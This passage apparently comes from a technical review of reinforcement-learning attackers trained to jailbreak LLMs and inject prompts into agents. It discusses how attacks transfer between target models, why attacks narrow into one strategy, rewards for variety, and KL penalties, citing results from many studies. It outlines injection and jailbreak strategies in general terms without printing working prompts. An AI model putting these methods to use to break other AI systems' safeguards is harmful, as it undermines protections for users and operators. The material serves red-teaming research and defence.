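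A shared name and developer are poor grounds for expecting an attack to transfer between models. The attacker that succeeded 92% of the time on GPT-5-mini never succeeded on GPT-5. Attacks learned on SecAlign-8B did work 99% of the time on SecAlign-70B, a model almost nine times as large, but that may be because similar training against injections left the same weakness in both.

The individual numbers are somewhat uncertain. With 100 goals, a true success rate of 3% would still produce no successes about one time in 20. Wen and colleagues also found that attackers trained from different random seeds could settle on different strategies, so an attacker from a second run against the same target might transfer quite differently.

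### Transfer in longer conversations

Target gaps also appear in jailbreaks that unfold over several turns. He and colleagues trained separate TRACE attackers against Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, as well as one attacker against the last two together. Averaged over three sets of harmful requests, the success rates at one attempt were as follows:

| Trained against | Tested on Qwen | Tested on Llama | Tested on gpt-oss |
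|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 43% | 23% | 21% |
| Qwen | 91% | 41% | 43% |
| Llama | 87% | 78% | 51% |
| gpt-oss | 87% | 57% | 80% |
| gpt-oss and Llama | 90% | 87% | 84% |

The attacker trained against Qwen succeeded 91% of the time on Qwen and 42% on average on the two model families it had not trained against. The untrained attacker averaged 22% on those two families, so training nearly doubled success on them but widened the gap between them and Qwen from 21 points to 49. This is overfitting in the milder sense, since the attacker learned something general but much more that was specific to Qwen. These figures come from the HarmBench classifier, which TRACE also used as its judge during training, so they may include some judge error.

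Attackers trained on the more robust models seem to transfer better to model families they had not met. He and colleagues suggest that stronger targets give more informative feedback. The averages on unseen families, 72% for the gpt-oss attacker and 69% for the Llama attacker, exaggerate the advantage because they include Qwen, which is easy to attack, while the Qwen attacker's average does not. The differences are smaller when attackers are compared on the same test model. On Llama, the gpt-oss attacker scores 57% and the Qwen attacker 41%, and on gpt-oss, the Llama attacker scores 51% and the Qwen attacker 43%.

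Success fell less on models from the same family than on models from other families. On HarmBench requests, the attacker trained on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen had a success rate of 88% on that model, 71% on the 14-billion version, 67% on the 32-billion version and 64% on the 72-billion version, compared with 43% on gpt-oss and 45% on Llama. Larger models may be harder to jailbreak in general, in which case the fall within the Qwen family overstates how specific the attacks were to the 7-billion version.

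The best evidence that a reward can make an attacker overfit comes from He et al., who trained attackers with and without TRACE's optional refusal penalty. The penalty lowers the attacker's reward whenever the target refuses during the conversation, and lowers it more for early refusals.

| Trained against → tested on | Without refusal penalty | With refusal penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B → same model | 88.5% | 92.1% |
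| Gemma3-27B → same model | 76.5% | 83.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B → gpt-oss-20b | 66.2% | 41.4% |
| Gemma3-27B → Gemini-2.5-Flash | 68.8% | 48.0% |
| Gemma3-27B → Gemini-2.5-Pro | 70.2% | 31.2% |

The penalty added 4 to 7 points on the training target and subtracted 21 to 39 points on the others. The strength of the test targets cannot explain this, because each row compares attackers on the same model. He and colleagues did not measure variation between independent training runs, but a loss this large in all three transfers is unlikely to be an accident of one run.

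The likely reason is that models refuse at different points. In successful conversations with gpt-oss, 2% of the attacker's opening messages were openly unsafe, compared with 31% for Llama. An attacker penalised for each refusal has a strong incentive to learn exactly what its training target tolerates, and those limits differ on another model. With the penalty, the attacker became more openly harmful in the middle of the conversation. The penalty would therefore be a poor choice for an attacker meant for several systems.

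The penalty also makes it harder to compare training targets. The Qwen attacker's scores in the transfer results match those of the version trained with the penalty. An attacker trained on Qwen without the penalty reached 66% on gpt-oss, compared with 51% for the attacker trained on Llama. Some of the apparent advantage of stronger training targets may therefore come from the choice of reward.

### Training against several fixed targets

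The obvious remedy is to reward attacks that work on more than one system. In the three-strategy model, suppose the reward is the average success on the original target and a second target where the specific strategy works 10% of the time. The general strategy then averages (60 + 50) / 2 = 55%, and the specific one averages (90 + 10) / 2 = 50%. At β = 0.05, the attacker uses the general strategy 96% of the time. Compared with training on the original target alone, the attacker's success rises from 11% to 48% on the second target but falls by 28 points, from 89% to 61%, on the original.

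The second target helps only if it does not have the same quirk. Suppose instead that it is so weak that both strategies always work on it. The general strategy then earns 80% and the specific one 95%, which shrinks the specific strategy's advantage from 30 points to 15. The two strategies' shares become equal at a β of about 0.07 instead of 0.14, so the second target only delays the specific strategy's takeover.

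This may be why training on two targets did so little to improve transfer in some of Wen and colleagues' runs. Their reward was the fraction of the training targets that an attack broke, and they added Llama-3.1-8B to each robust target mainly to give the attacker some successes to learn from. That worked for GPT-4o, where success was 0% after training on Llama alone and 98% after training on both Llama and GPT-4o. But an attacker trained on Llama and GPT-5-mini still failed on GPT-5. Almost any working injection succeeds on Llama, so including it in training does not filter out attacks that rely on a quirk of GPT-5-mini.

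He et al. trained their two-target attacker on two relatively robust models, gpt-oss and Llama. It averaged 86% on these two and 90% on Qwen, which it had not been trained on. The Qwen result is only a small improvement, because the attackers trained on gpt-oss or Llama alone had already reached 87% there. Commercial models offer a better test. The two-target attacker succeeded 80% of the time on Gemini-2.5-Flash and 78% on Gemini-2.5-Pro, against 69% and 70% for the attacker trained only on Gemma3-27B without the refusal penalty. On GPT-4o, it scored 75%, against 71% for the attacker trained on gpt-oss alone. The gains on the Gemini models are large enough to matter, though the attackers being compared were trained on different models as well as different numbers of models.

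Yin and colleagues trained attackers on several targets in turn, and the choice of earlier targets made a large difference. An attacker trained on GPT-4o-mini and then on GPT-5.6-Luna broke only 1.4% of the test cases on Luna within ten attempts. With GPT-5-nano in place of GPT-4o-mini, the figure was 87.5%. Moving straight from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5.6-Terra gave 1.6% on Terra, but training on Luna in between raised this to 45.0%. Success on an easier model is thus useful preparation only if some of the learned attacks also work on the next one. Yin and colleagues check this before each stage by freezing the attacker and measuring its success on the next target, which takes much less compute than a failed training run.

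Training on Terra raised the attacker's success within ten attempts on Luna, its previous target, from 87.5% to 93.8%. The attacker also broke 47.3% of the cases on GPT-6-Luna, one of six models on which it had never trained. It may have transferred well because it was still far from mastering Terra, where it succeeded in only 18.3% of single attempts. In the three-strategy model, success on other targets is still rising at that stage. Further training on another of the six, Muse-Spark-1.2, raised its success there from 35.5% to 82.3%, so even an attacker that transfers well can gain much from training on a particular model.

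A developer who wants an attacker that works on several systems can use the same kind of test to decide when to stop training. The developer would save copies of the attacker during training, try each on a target kept out of training, and keep the copy that scores highest. That score slightly overstates how well the copy transfers, because it is partly due to chance, so a fair estimate requires testing the copy on another new target.

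### From robust agents to weaker ones

If robust models have few weaknesses that other models don't share, attacks that break them might work on almost any model. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in fixed injections that were not optimised by reinforcement learning. The benchmark combined 18 tasks on copies of popular websites with 35 injection templates, giving 630 cases, and counted an injection as successful when the agent clicked a planted button or link. The injections succeeded in 80 cases against GPT-5 and 273 against DeepSeek-R1.

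On average, 82.5% of the injections that worked on GPT-5 also worked on each of the other five models, compared with 39.1% of those that worked on DeepSeek-R1. From GPT-5 to DeepSeek-R1, 88.8% of successful injections transferred, compared with 26.0% in the other direction. Korgul and colleagues conclude that an adversary can develop attacks on the most robust agent and expect them to work on weaker ones.

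Much of this asymmetry is arithmetic, because the same overlap is always a larger fraction of the smaller set. The 71 injections that worked on both models are 88.8% of the 80 that worked on one and 26.0% of the 273 that worked on the other. The few injections that work on a model can transfer well even if the model isn't robust. Only 17% of the injections worked on Llama 4 Maverick, perhaps partly because it was bad at using websites; it completed only 22% of the ordinary tasks. Those injections still worked on other models 70% of the time on average, about the same as the injections that worked on Claude Sonnet 3.7, which completed 83% of the tasks.

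The size of the overlap is more informative than its direction. Of the 80 injections that worked on GPT-5, 71 also worked on DeepSeek-R1, compared with about 35 expected if success on the two were unrelated. The web page explains part of the excess, since 77 of the 80 used a button and buttons also worked better on DeepSeek-R1. Assuming that half of the 630 cases used buttons, that difference alone would raise the expected overlap to about 48. The remaining 23 or so shared successes suggest that the two agents also share weaknesses to particular tasks or wording.

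Learned attacks show the same asymmetry less reliably, because training can find quirks in a robust target too. In Wen and colleagues' results, an attacker trained partly on GPT-5 succeeded 63% of the time on GPT-4o, while one trained on GPT-4o succeeded 1% of the time on GPT-5. But the first attacker scored only 6% on Claude-3.5-Sonnet, a much older model on which a specialised attacker reached 83%. Training on a robust target may improve the odds of transfer, but it does not guarantee that the attacks will work on every weaker system.

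### When shared weaknesses dominate

Some attackers trained on one target work almost as well on another. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) left the model that writes the attacks unchanged and trained a small network to choose its instructions. The network, which has about 2,200 weights in its simplest form, picks a harmful request and a known jailbreak tactic from large collections. It is a bandit, a reinforcement-learning method that makes one choice, receives a reward and updates its estimate of which choices earn rewards. Zymet and colleagues trained it for 10,000 trials on one older model, Mistral-7B or Llama-3-70B, then used it for 5,000 trials on the other without retraining. They used a cautious version, which explored more, and an aggressive version, which concentrated on choices that had worked.

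| Transfer | Version | Random choice on new target | Transferred network | Network trained on new target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Mistral | Cautious | 25.2% | 31.2% | 36.3% |
| Llama → Mistral | Aggressive | 25.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |
| Mistral → Llama | Cautious | 8.8% | 18.4% | 15.5% |
| Mistral → Llama | Aggressive | 8.8% | 25.4% | 45.0% |

The transferred networks' success rates were between 56% and 119% of those of networks trained on the new target. These percentages overstate how well the attacks transfer, for two reasons. First, random choice already succeeds part of the time. If only the improvement over random choice counts, the aggressive network kept 96% of it when moved from Llama to Mistral but 46% when moved from Mistral to Llama. Second, the figures for networks trained on the new target include their early trials, when they had learned little, while the transferred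 networks had already finished training. Still, all four transferred networks did better than random choice, so they had learned something that applied to both models.

The design probably limits overfitting, because the network can only select from tactics people have already used, and once a combination has succeeded, the system does not allow it again. In terms of the three-strategy model, this removes many of the specific attacks that a language model could invent by varying its wording freely, but it also limits what the attacker can discover.

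Unrestricted attackers can transfer well too. In *MJ* (2026), a study of multi-turn jailbreaks, an attacker trained against Llama-3.1-8B did nearly as well on average on models it had not trained against, and a stronger attacker model improved transfer. Such results depend on the choice of test models. The attacker that He and colleagues trained on Llama reached 87% on Qwen but only 51% on gpt-oss, so testing on Qwen alone would have made it look completely general. *SoK* (2026), a comparison of jailbreak methods, found that several attacks succeeded more often on new models than on their original targets, but even the method with the best transfer averaged only about 43% on new models.

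Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tried to predict when a jailbreak would transfer from one model to another. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and sampled ten responses to each of the 10,329 prompts from 20 open models. They defined a prompt's strength on a model as its average score for harmful, useful answers. They tested how well strength on one model predicted whether the same prompt would get at least one sufficiently harmful answer from another.

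To compare two models, they used 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others that a model represents most similarly in one of its later layers. This gives a set of links between prompts for each model, G and G′, and the similarity of the models is

similarity = |G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|

or the number of links that both have divided by the number that at least one has. It is 1 when the models group the prompts identically and 0 when they have no links in common.

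Angell and colleagues found that a jailbreak's strength on one model better predicted its success on another when the two models were more similar. Some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer, but no highly similar pair showed weak transfer. The relationship between similarity and transfer was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters. They also made some models more similar by training one to imitate another's answers to harmless requests. Jailbreaks, including new ones optimised against the imitator, then transferred better from the imitator to the original. This suggests that similarity helps cause transfer, though imitation may also change the model in other ways.

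Their finding about strength seems to contradict the three-strategy model, in which the attack that is strongest on the training target transfers worst, but the attacks were selected differently. Angell and colleagues mostly measured a fixed collection of prompts that nobody had tuned to the model being tested, so a prompt that worked well probably exploited a common weakness. Reinforcement learning selects attacks for their success on the target model, and the longer it continues, the more of that success can come from that model's quirks. A strong result against one model is therefore better evidence of a shared weakness when the attack wasn't tuned to that model.

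## Why the attacks become alike

Even with an accurate judge, an attacker may end up writing nearly the same message every time. This loss of variety is called narrowing, also known as mode collapse or diversity collapse. A developer usually trains an attacker to find many weaknesses, but a thousand successful attacks may all expose the same one.

### Wording, strategy and goal

Attacks can be alike in their wording, their strategy or their goal. Two messages to the email assistant differ only in wording if both claim, in different words, that the assistant has already finished the owner's request. They differ in strategy if one makes this claim and the other disguises its instruction as an entry in a to-do list. They differ in goal if one is meant to make the assistant label a newsletter and the other to make it forward a private message.

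The training tasks normally set the goal, so an attacker can narrow its range of goals only by ignoring its task. Beutel and colleagues saw this in 2024 when they trained jailbreak attackers against GPT-4 Turbo. Half of the success reward depended on getting the specific harmful answer named in the task, and the other half came from a general classifier of harmful content. The attackers mostly satisfied the general classifier. Only 3% to 15% of their attacks met the specific criterion, depending on the training method. The problem did not arise in the team's prompt-injection experiments, where the specific criterion alone decided success.

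Researchers often measure variety with embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. This measure can depend more on an attack's goal than on its strategy. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of jailbreak prompts on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. With one embedding model, prompts with the same harmful request and the same strategy had an average similarity of 0.72. Changing the strategy lowered this to 0.65, while changing the request lowered it to 0.35. Attacks with many different goals can therefore look varied on average even if they all use one strategy. A fairer measure compares attacks written for the same goal or removes the goal's contribution from the embeddings.

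### Why a reward for success causes narrowing

Suppose two strategies work on the email assistant, one 60% of the time and the other 50%. If the attacker uses the better strategy with probability q, its expected reward is

0.6q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5 + 0.1q

which is highest when q is 1. The developer would like to know about both weaknesses, but the reward does not count weaknesses. It counts successes, and each attempt with the weaker strategy costs a tenth of a success on average.

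A KL penalty slows this process, as in the three-strategy model. If the two strategies start equally common, ideal training leaves them in a ratio of 2.7 to 1 when the penalty weight is 0.1 and 148 to 1 when it is 0.02.

When both strategies succeed equally often, every mixture of them earns the same expected reward. Without a KL penalty, nothing keeps the mixture stable, so it can drift by chance. A strategy that happens to do well in one pass becomes more common in the next, while a rare one may disappear from the samples. In a group of 16 attacks, a strategy with a 1% share is absent 85% of the time, and an absent strategy earns no reward that could bring it back. This may explain why Wen and colleagues' attackers differed between random seeds, even though each tended to use a single pattern for every goal.

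### Sampling in proportion to reward

Training can aim for a different result, in which the attacker writes each attack with a probability proportional to its reward:

π(a) = R(a) / Z, where Z is the sum of R over all possible attacks

If the two strategies above covered equally many attacks, the attacker would use them 55% and 45% of the time instead of dropping the weaker one. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) introduced this approach to red teaming, using generative flow networks (GFlowNets), a family of methods for learning such distributions.

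An attacker that samples attacks in exact proportion to their reward may mostly choose weak ones, because weak attacks can greatly outnumber strong ones. Suppose ten attacks work 90% of the time and a thousand work 10% of the time. The attacker would choose a strong attack only 8% of the time, and its overall success rate would be 17%. Raising the reward to the fourth power before sampling increases these figures to 98% and 89%. Higher powers bring the attacker closer to ordinary reward maximisation, so someone still has to choose how much success to trade for variety. The 2024 study found this choice difficult in practice, so it used the GFlowNet only to collect high-reward attacks, then restarted from the original model and trained it to imitate them.

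These samplers can also narrow. Z is a sum over every possible text, so the standard method has to estimate it during training, and a poor estimate can push the policy towards a few high-reward attacks. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, avoid the estimate by comparing attacks in pairs. For any two attacks, the target distribution requires

π(a₁) / π(a₂) = R(a₁) / R(a₂)

and Z has cancelled out. Their method also ignores pairs with nearly equal rewards, where the difference may be noise, and gives no reward to text containing very improbable tokens, because classifiers sometimes assign gibberish a moderate toxicity score. It found 134 unique attacks, compared with 17 for the earlier GFlowNet method, with an attack success rate of 92%.

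In theory, only the proportional distribution optimises the pairwise comparison, provided the policy gives every text some probability. Language models technically meet this condition, but a strategy that appears once in a million attacks will rarely enter a comparison. *Active Attacks* (2025) found that GFlowNet attackers still settled on a few easy kinds of attack, often within a single category of harm.

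### Narrowing with a fixed and a changing defender

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, followed narrowing through three runs of co-training, in which the defender (the target model) also learned. The measure was attack diversity retention, or ADR. For each of 26 test requests, the attacker wrote eight attacks, and d is the average distance between their embeddings. Then

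ADR = (sum of d after training) / (sum of d before training)

so a value of 1 means that the attacks are as spread out as at the start, and 0.75 means that a quarter of the spread has gone. After 24 attacker updates, the three runs had ADRs of 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. Success at the first attempt had risen from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. Requests framed as fiction or hypotheticals grew from 14% of successful training attacks in the first three updates to 63% in the last three.

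The defender was learning in all three runs, so the experiment could not show whether changes in the defender had caused the narrowing. Tava's follow-up compared three arms over 24 iterations, with one run per arm and the same random seed. In the first arm, the defender was frozen. In the second, it trained on successful attacks after every second attacker iteration. The third also updated the defender but halved the attacker's learning rate. The success rates below are the share of all test attacks that worked against the original, untrained defender.

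| | Frozen defender | Co-trained defender | Co-trained, half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR at iteration 12 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| ADR at iteration 24 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| First iteration with ADR below 0.75 | 10 | 16 | 19 |
| Success rate at iteration 12 | 61% | 50% | 16% |
| Success rate at iteration 24 | 67% | 84% | 53% |

The attacker's attacks became less varied even with a frozen defender, so defender updates are not necessary for narrowing. In this experiment, defender updates delayed narrowing by about six iterations, but attacks were almost equally narrow by the end in both arms. With the lower learning rate, the attacker had lost almost no variety by iteration 12, but it had also learned much less, so this result alone does not show that a lower rate prevents narrowing. Among checkpoints with success rates between 40% and 50%, average ADR was 0.75 with the lower learning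 rate, 0.68 with the frozen defender and 0.93 with ordinary co-training. Each average covers at most four checkpoints.

An attacker can become effective before its attacks narrow. At iteration 8, the co-trained attacker could break 92% of the test requests within eight attempts, and its ADR was 1.11, higher than before training. A developer who saved that checkpoint would have had an attacker that was both effective and varied.

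To see what drove the later decline, Tava matched each new attack with the most similar attack for the same request in the previous iteration. If that earlier attack had succeeded, the new one was 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed during iterations 2 to 12. This advantage was about the same in all three arms and did not shrink noticeably after defender updates. From the first iteration, successful attacks were also more alike than attacks in general, so training that favoured them would tend to reduce variety.

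The attackers also came to open most of their messages the same way. With the frozen defender, the most common four-word opening appeared in 26% of training attacks at iteration 1, 66% at iteration 12 and 80% to 92% over the last four iterations. In the co-trained arm, the share was 7% to 16% around iterations 7 to 11 and 83% to 88% at the end. Attacks with the common opening had success rates 5 to 16 percentage points higher than the others.

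The attacks without it were far from useless. Late in the co-trained run, they succeeded 52% of the time, against 62% for attacks with the common opening. GRPO scores each attack against the average of its group, however. If 85% of the attacks share the opening, the average success rate is 60.5% and the standard deviation is 0.49, so the remaining attacks have an average advantage of

(0.52 − 0.605) / 0.49 = −0.17

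Tava measured between −0.12 and −0.18 over iterations 17 to 21. Training made attacks less likely even though they worked about half the time, because the alternative worked slightly more often.

The experiment also ruled out some technical explanations. The attacks sampled for each update were as varied as the full set, so sampling did not cause the narrowing. Unusually large updates cannot be the main cause either, since the arm with the lower learning rate had none before its ADR fell. Longer attacks explain part of the decline. Adjusted for length, the final ADRs were 0.57 for the frozen arm, 0.68 for the co-trained arm and 0.84 for the arm with the lower learning rate.

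ADR does not show at which level variety has declined. The overlap in three-word sequences hardly changed in any arm, but it was already close to its limit. In one of the three earlier runs, the mix of broad strategy families became more even while attacks within each family became more alike. A falling ADR may therefore reflect a loss of strategies, but does not establish one.

The timing is uncertain because each arm was run only once. The frozen and co-trained arms had identical settings until the first defender update, after iteration 2, yet their ADRs already differed by 0.16. The frozen arm also had two exceptionally large updates at the start, which may have made it narrow earlier. All results beyond iteration 12 are exploratory, as are the analyses of neighbours and openings. Tava used one embedding model and one judge, without a human check, so the common opening may have biased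 the judge more than it weakened the defender. The experiment also did not vary the reward, which would directly test whether rewarding only success causes the narrowing.

### Paying for variety

In 2024 experiments by Beutel and colleagues, an attacker rewarded only for success (with a penalty for length) succeeded 96% of the time, but the average distance between its attacks was 0.02. For an untrained attacker, the distance was 0.24 and the success rate was 1%. The simplest remedy is to reward variety as well as success.

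Their multi-step method had the attacker write a series of attacks on the same goal, with its earlier attempts in view. Each new attack earned a reward for success multiplied by a reward for variety,

1 − (similarity to the most similar earlier attack)

measured after removing the part of the embeddings that represented the goal. Multiplication meant that a varied attack earned little if it failed. This attacker succeeded 79% of the time, and its score for variety of style was 0.48, compared with 0.05 for the attacker trained only for success. Beutel and colleagues had to add the length penalty because an attacker could easily raise its variety score by padding its messages with arbitrary text.

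Wen and colleagues had the same problem with prompt injections. They tried four measures of similarity as extra rewards, including word overlap, embeddings and ratings from a language model. Lower similarity scores in this table should mean more variety.

| Extra reward for reducing | Word overlap | Embedding similarity | Similarity rated by a language model | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
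| Nothing | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 100% |
| Word overlap | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 100% |
| Embedding similarity | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Rated similarity | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 98% |

Each attacker became much more varied by the measure in its reward, and its attacks succeeded almost as often. But when Wen and colleagues read the attacks, they found the same strategy repeated. The attacker rewarded for low word overlap changed capital letters and phrasing, while the attacker rewarded for low embedding similarity put an irrelevant question before an otherwise unchanged injection.

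A variety score is a proxy, and training can exploit its errors as it does a judge's. Checking the results with a second measure helps only sometimes. For the attacker trained on word overlap, embedding similarity rose from 0.65 to 0.72, which exposed the problem. But the language model's similarity rating was also wrong about the irrelevant questions, falling from 0.96 to 0.01, even though it was not used to train that attacker.

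### Paying for new strategies

A better reward would recognise a familiar strategy in new words. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, use a language model to describe how each successful injection redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. An algorithm then reduces thousands of descriptions to a smaller dictionary of recurring strategies. For each new attack, another language model rates from 0 to 1 how fully the dictionary explains it. The extra reward is

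success × (1 − explained)

so a reworded version of a known strategy earns almost nothing extra, and neither does an original attack that fails. The dictionary grows during training but keeps its old entries. Otherwise the attacker could collect the reward repeatedly by switching back and forth between two strategies.

He, Wang and colleagues also used these dictionaries to examine two existing methods, RL-Hammer (Wen and colleagues) and PISmith. If an attacker keeps finding new strategies, a dictionary built from its successes should explain more and more of an unrelated set of attacks. With Qwen3-4B as the target, RL-Hammer's dictionary levelled off at about 0.20 and PISmith's stopped improving after two of the nine measurement intervals, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. This comparison somewhat favours PIPETTE because its attacker trained on the same type of score.

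Song and colleagues combine two rewards for variety in multi-turn jailbreaks. One favours strategies that are rare among the attacks written for the same request, and the other favours text that differs from other attacks once the request is removed from the embeddings. An attack must pass an effectiveness threshold to earn either reward. The team trained the attacker against Llama-3.1-8B, then labelled its successful attacks on three newer models using a separate list of 397 fine-grained strategies.

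The comparison used equal numbers of successful attacks from each attacker, because one with more successes to label could otherwise appear more varied. CoFiBreak used 1.9 times as many strategies as SEMA, the strongest earlier attacker, on GPT-5-mini, 1.6 times as many on Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.0 times as many on Gemini 3.1 Pro. These strategies came from a different list than the one used in training, so it is less likely that the attacker had merely learned to satisfy its training labels, though a language model could still mislabel attacks under both lists.

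Smaller tests on 30 requests show what the parts of the reward contribute:

| Version | Success at first attempt | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 66.7% | 0.26 |
| No reward for rare strategies | 57.3% | 0.24 |
| No reward for different text | 60.0% | 0.18 |
| No effectiveness threshold | 41.3% | 0.32 |

Without the threshold, the attacker gains variety but loses more than a third of its success, presumably because it is rewarded for unusual attacks that do little. Too large a reward for variety has a similar effect. Roughly doubling the reward's weight from the standard setting lowered success within five attempts from 93% to 73%. The method also relies on a fixed list of strategies during training, so it can encourage the use of neglected strategies on the list but cannot recognise new ones.

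### High scores and easy patches

The attack success rate is the share of cases an attacker breaks, and an attacker can break nearly all of them by exploiting one weakness. Suppose the email assistant has ten weaknesses. A narrow attacker exploits one of them and succeeds 90% of the time, while a broad attacker tries all ten and succeeds 60% of the time. The broad attacker's results would let the developer fix all ten weaknesses, whereas the narrow attacker's would reveal only one. If the developer fixed that one and retested with the narrow attacker, the success rate would fall from 90% to zero, and the repair would look complete even though nine weaknesses remained.

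Wen and colleagues found that some of their attacker models had learned little more than a fixed introduction and ending to place around any goal. Someone could reuse these without running the model. A defender may only need to recognise them to block most of the model's attacks.

He, Wang and colleagues tested how much a defender learns from such attacks. They trained agents to resist the injections each attacker had found, then tested them against three unfamiliar kinds of attack on 40 new test cases. The table gives the success rate of the most successful attack, so lower figures mean a safer agent.

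| Agent and defensive training | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation of safe behaviour | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation of safe behaviour | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

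PISmith broke 69% of the training cases on Qwen3-4B and RL-Hammer only 33%, yet training on PISmith's attacks produced a less robust agent than training on RL-Hammer's in three of the four comparisons. One test case is worth 2.5 points, so most of these differences are tiny, and only the 20-point gap on Qwen3-4B is substantial. The results show that an attacker that breaks more cases does not necessarily produce better training data, but they do not show that it usually produces worse data. The evidence for PIPETTE's attacks is stronger, because they gave the best result in every row, by three to six cases. PIPETTE also had more successful attacks than the other attackers, which may account for some of the benefit.

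Even when attacks are narrow, the weakness they exploit can be hard to fix. In Tava's co-trained arm, the defender trained repeatedly on successful attacks, and by the later rounds it had learned to favour refusals in the training examples that Tava checked. The attacker still succeeded 57% to 65% of the time over the last four iterations, even though its attacks had repetitive openings. Each defender update lasted only about 12 optimisation steps, so longer training might have fixed the weakness.

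### Narrow attacks on other targets

A narrow attacker can transfer well if its one strategy exploits a weakness that many systems share. In the three-strategy model, an attacker that used only the general strategy would still succeed on other targets half the time. A more varied attacker that exploited ten quirks of its training target might fail on every other target.

Song and colleagues' comparison shows that a narrow attacker can outperform a broader one on unfamiliar models. On one set of harmful requests, SEMA's attacks had a variety score of 0.17, compared with 0.34 for TROJail, another trained attacker. Within ten attempts, SEMA broke 24% of the cases on Claude Opus 4.6 and 27% on GPT-5-mini, while TROJail broke 11% and 2%. SEMA was also the stronger attacker on Llama-3.1-8B, so these results do not isolate the effect of variety. On the same requests, SEMA also beat the much more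 varied CoFiBreak on GPT-5-mini, although CoFiBreak did better on a second set.

Variety protects an attacker against an unlucky choice of strategy. Suppose each strategy learned on one assistant has a 30% chance of working on the next, independently of the others, and always works there if it works at all. An attacker with one strategy has a 30% chance of succeeding, however many times it tries. An attacker that divides its attempts equally among five strategies has the same 30% chance on a single attempt, but an 83% chance that at least one of its strategies works. A comparison based on single attempts would miss this advantage, which appears only when the attacker can try several different attacks on the new target.

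## Drift away from the starting model and from the goal

"Adversarial drift" has no settled meaning in the literature on trained attackers, and "drift" alone can mean two things. The first is the attacker policy's movement away from its starting language model during training, which the KL penalty is meant to limit. The second is departure from the assigned goal, usually during a conversation with the target.

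### What the KL penalty buys and costs

The starting model learned from human text and rarely writes nonsense, so a policy that writes nonsense incurs a large KL penalty. Suppose the policy learns to insert, in every attack, a token that the starting model gave a one-in-a-million probability. That token alone adds ln 1,000,000, or 13.8, to the divergence. At a penalty weight of 0.1, this subtracts 1.38 from the reward, which is more than the reward of 1 for a successful attack. At a weight of 0.01, it subtracts only 0.14, so inserting the token increases the total reward if it raises the success rate by more than 14 percentage points.

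The penalty also encourages variety, as *PISmith* shows by splitting the divergence into two parts:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[ −log π₀(a | x) ] − E[ −log π(a | x) ]

The second average is the policy's entropy, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many texts. Entropy reduces the divergence, so the penalty encourages it. The first average is high when the policy writes texts that the starting model would seldom have written, so the penalty also pulls the policy back towards the starting model's behaviour. This preserves good behaviour in chatbot training, but an attacker's starting model is a general-purpose assistant with no particular skill at attacking, and *PISmith* argues that red teaming requires a large move away from it.

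The method therefore drops the pull towards the starting model and keeps a bonus for entropy. While successes are rare, the reward gives the policy little direction, and a constant bonus would push it towards random, incoherent text. So *PISmith* applies the bonus only when entropy falls below a threshold, and makes it stronger when the success rate is low.

In Wen and colleagues' experiments, the attacker reached a nearly perfect reward without a penalty. With the full penalty, it settled at a noticeably lower reward, even at a weight of 0.01. Dropping the penalty also saved memory and time, because training no longer had to run the starting model for comparison.

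### Training without the penalty

Wen and colleagues did not reward their attackers for fluency, but the attackers kept writing readable English. A filter that flags improbable text caught none of their attacks but 85% of those from GCG, an older method that searches for effective strings of tokens. The researchers attribute the readability to the starting model's strong tendency to write natural language. Gradual training can preserve that tendency if nothing in the reward works against it.

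Wen and colleagues removed the penalty, but they also required the attacker to enclose its attack between special markers, and rewarded an attack only if it succeeded and followed this rule. Without the rule, some outputs became extremely long and repetitive, or ended in random tokens. A KL penalty might not have prevented the repetition, since a language model tends to give a high probability to a phrase that the text has started repeating.

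They also tried a separate reward for correct format, given whether or not the attack worked. Even when this reward was small, the attacker learned to produce the right format rather than successful attacks. The way GRPO normalises rewards probably explains this. Suppose all eight attacks in a group fail, but four have the right format and receive a bonus w. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both w/2, so the well-formatted attacks get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, whatever the size of w. Against a robust target, most groups contain no successful attack, so a tiny format bonus can influence training as strongly as a large one.

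A separate format reward can still work if the attacker has already learned the format. *SEMA* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a method for multi-turn jailbreaks, first fine-tunes the attacker on its own correctly formatted outputs, then adds a format reward during reinforcement learning. If every attack in a group earns the same format reward, the group's mean rises by that amount and the advantages don't change, so the format reward matters only when an attack breaks the format.

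The judge also affects whether text stays readable. Wen and colleagues' check on tool calls gave no reward for gibberish unless the target acted on it, whereas the toxicity classifiers in Kwon and colleagues' experiments could push an attacker towards it. Kwon and colleagues avoided a KL term because, in their GFlowNet method, it changes the distribution the attacker is meant to learn. Their filter for very improbable tokens does not change the reward for any other text, even text the starting model would rarely have written.

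### What a large divergence shows

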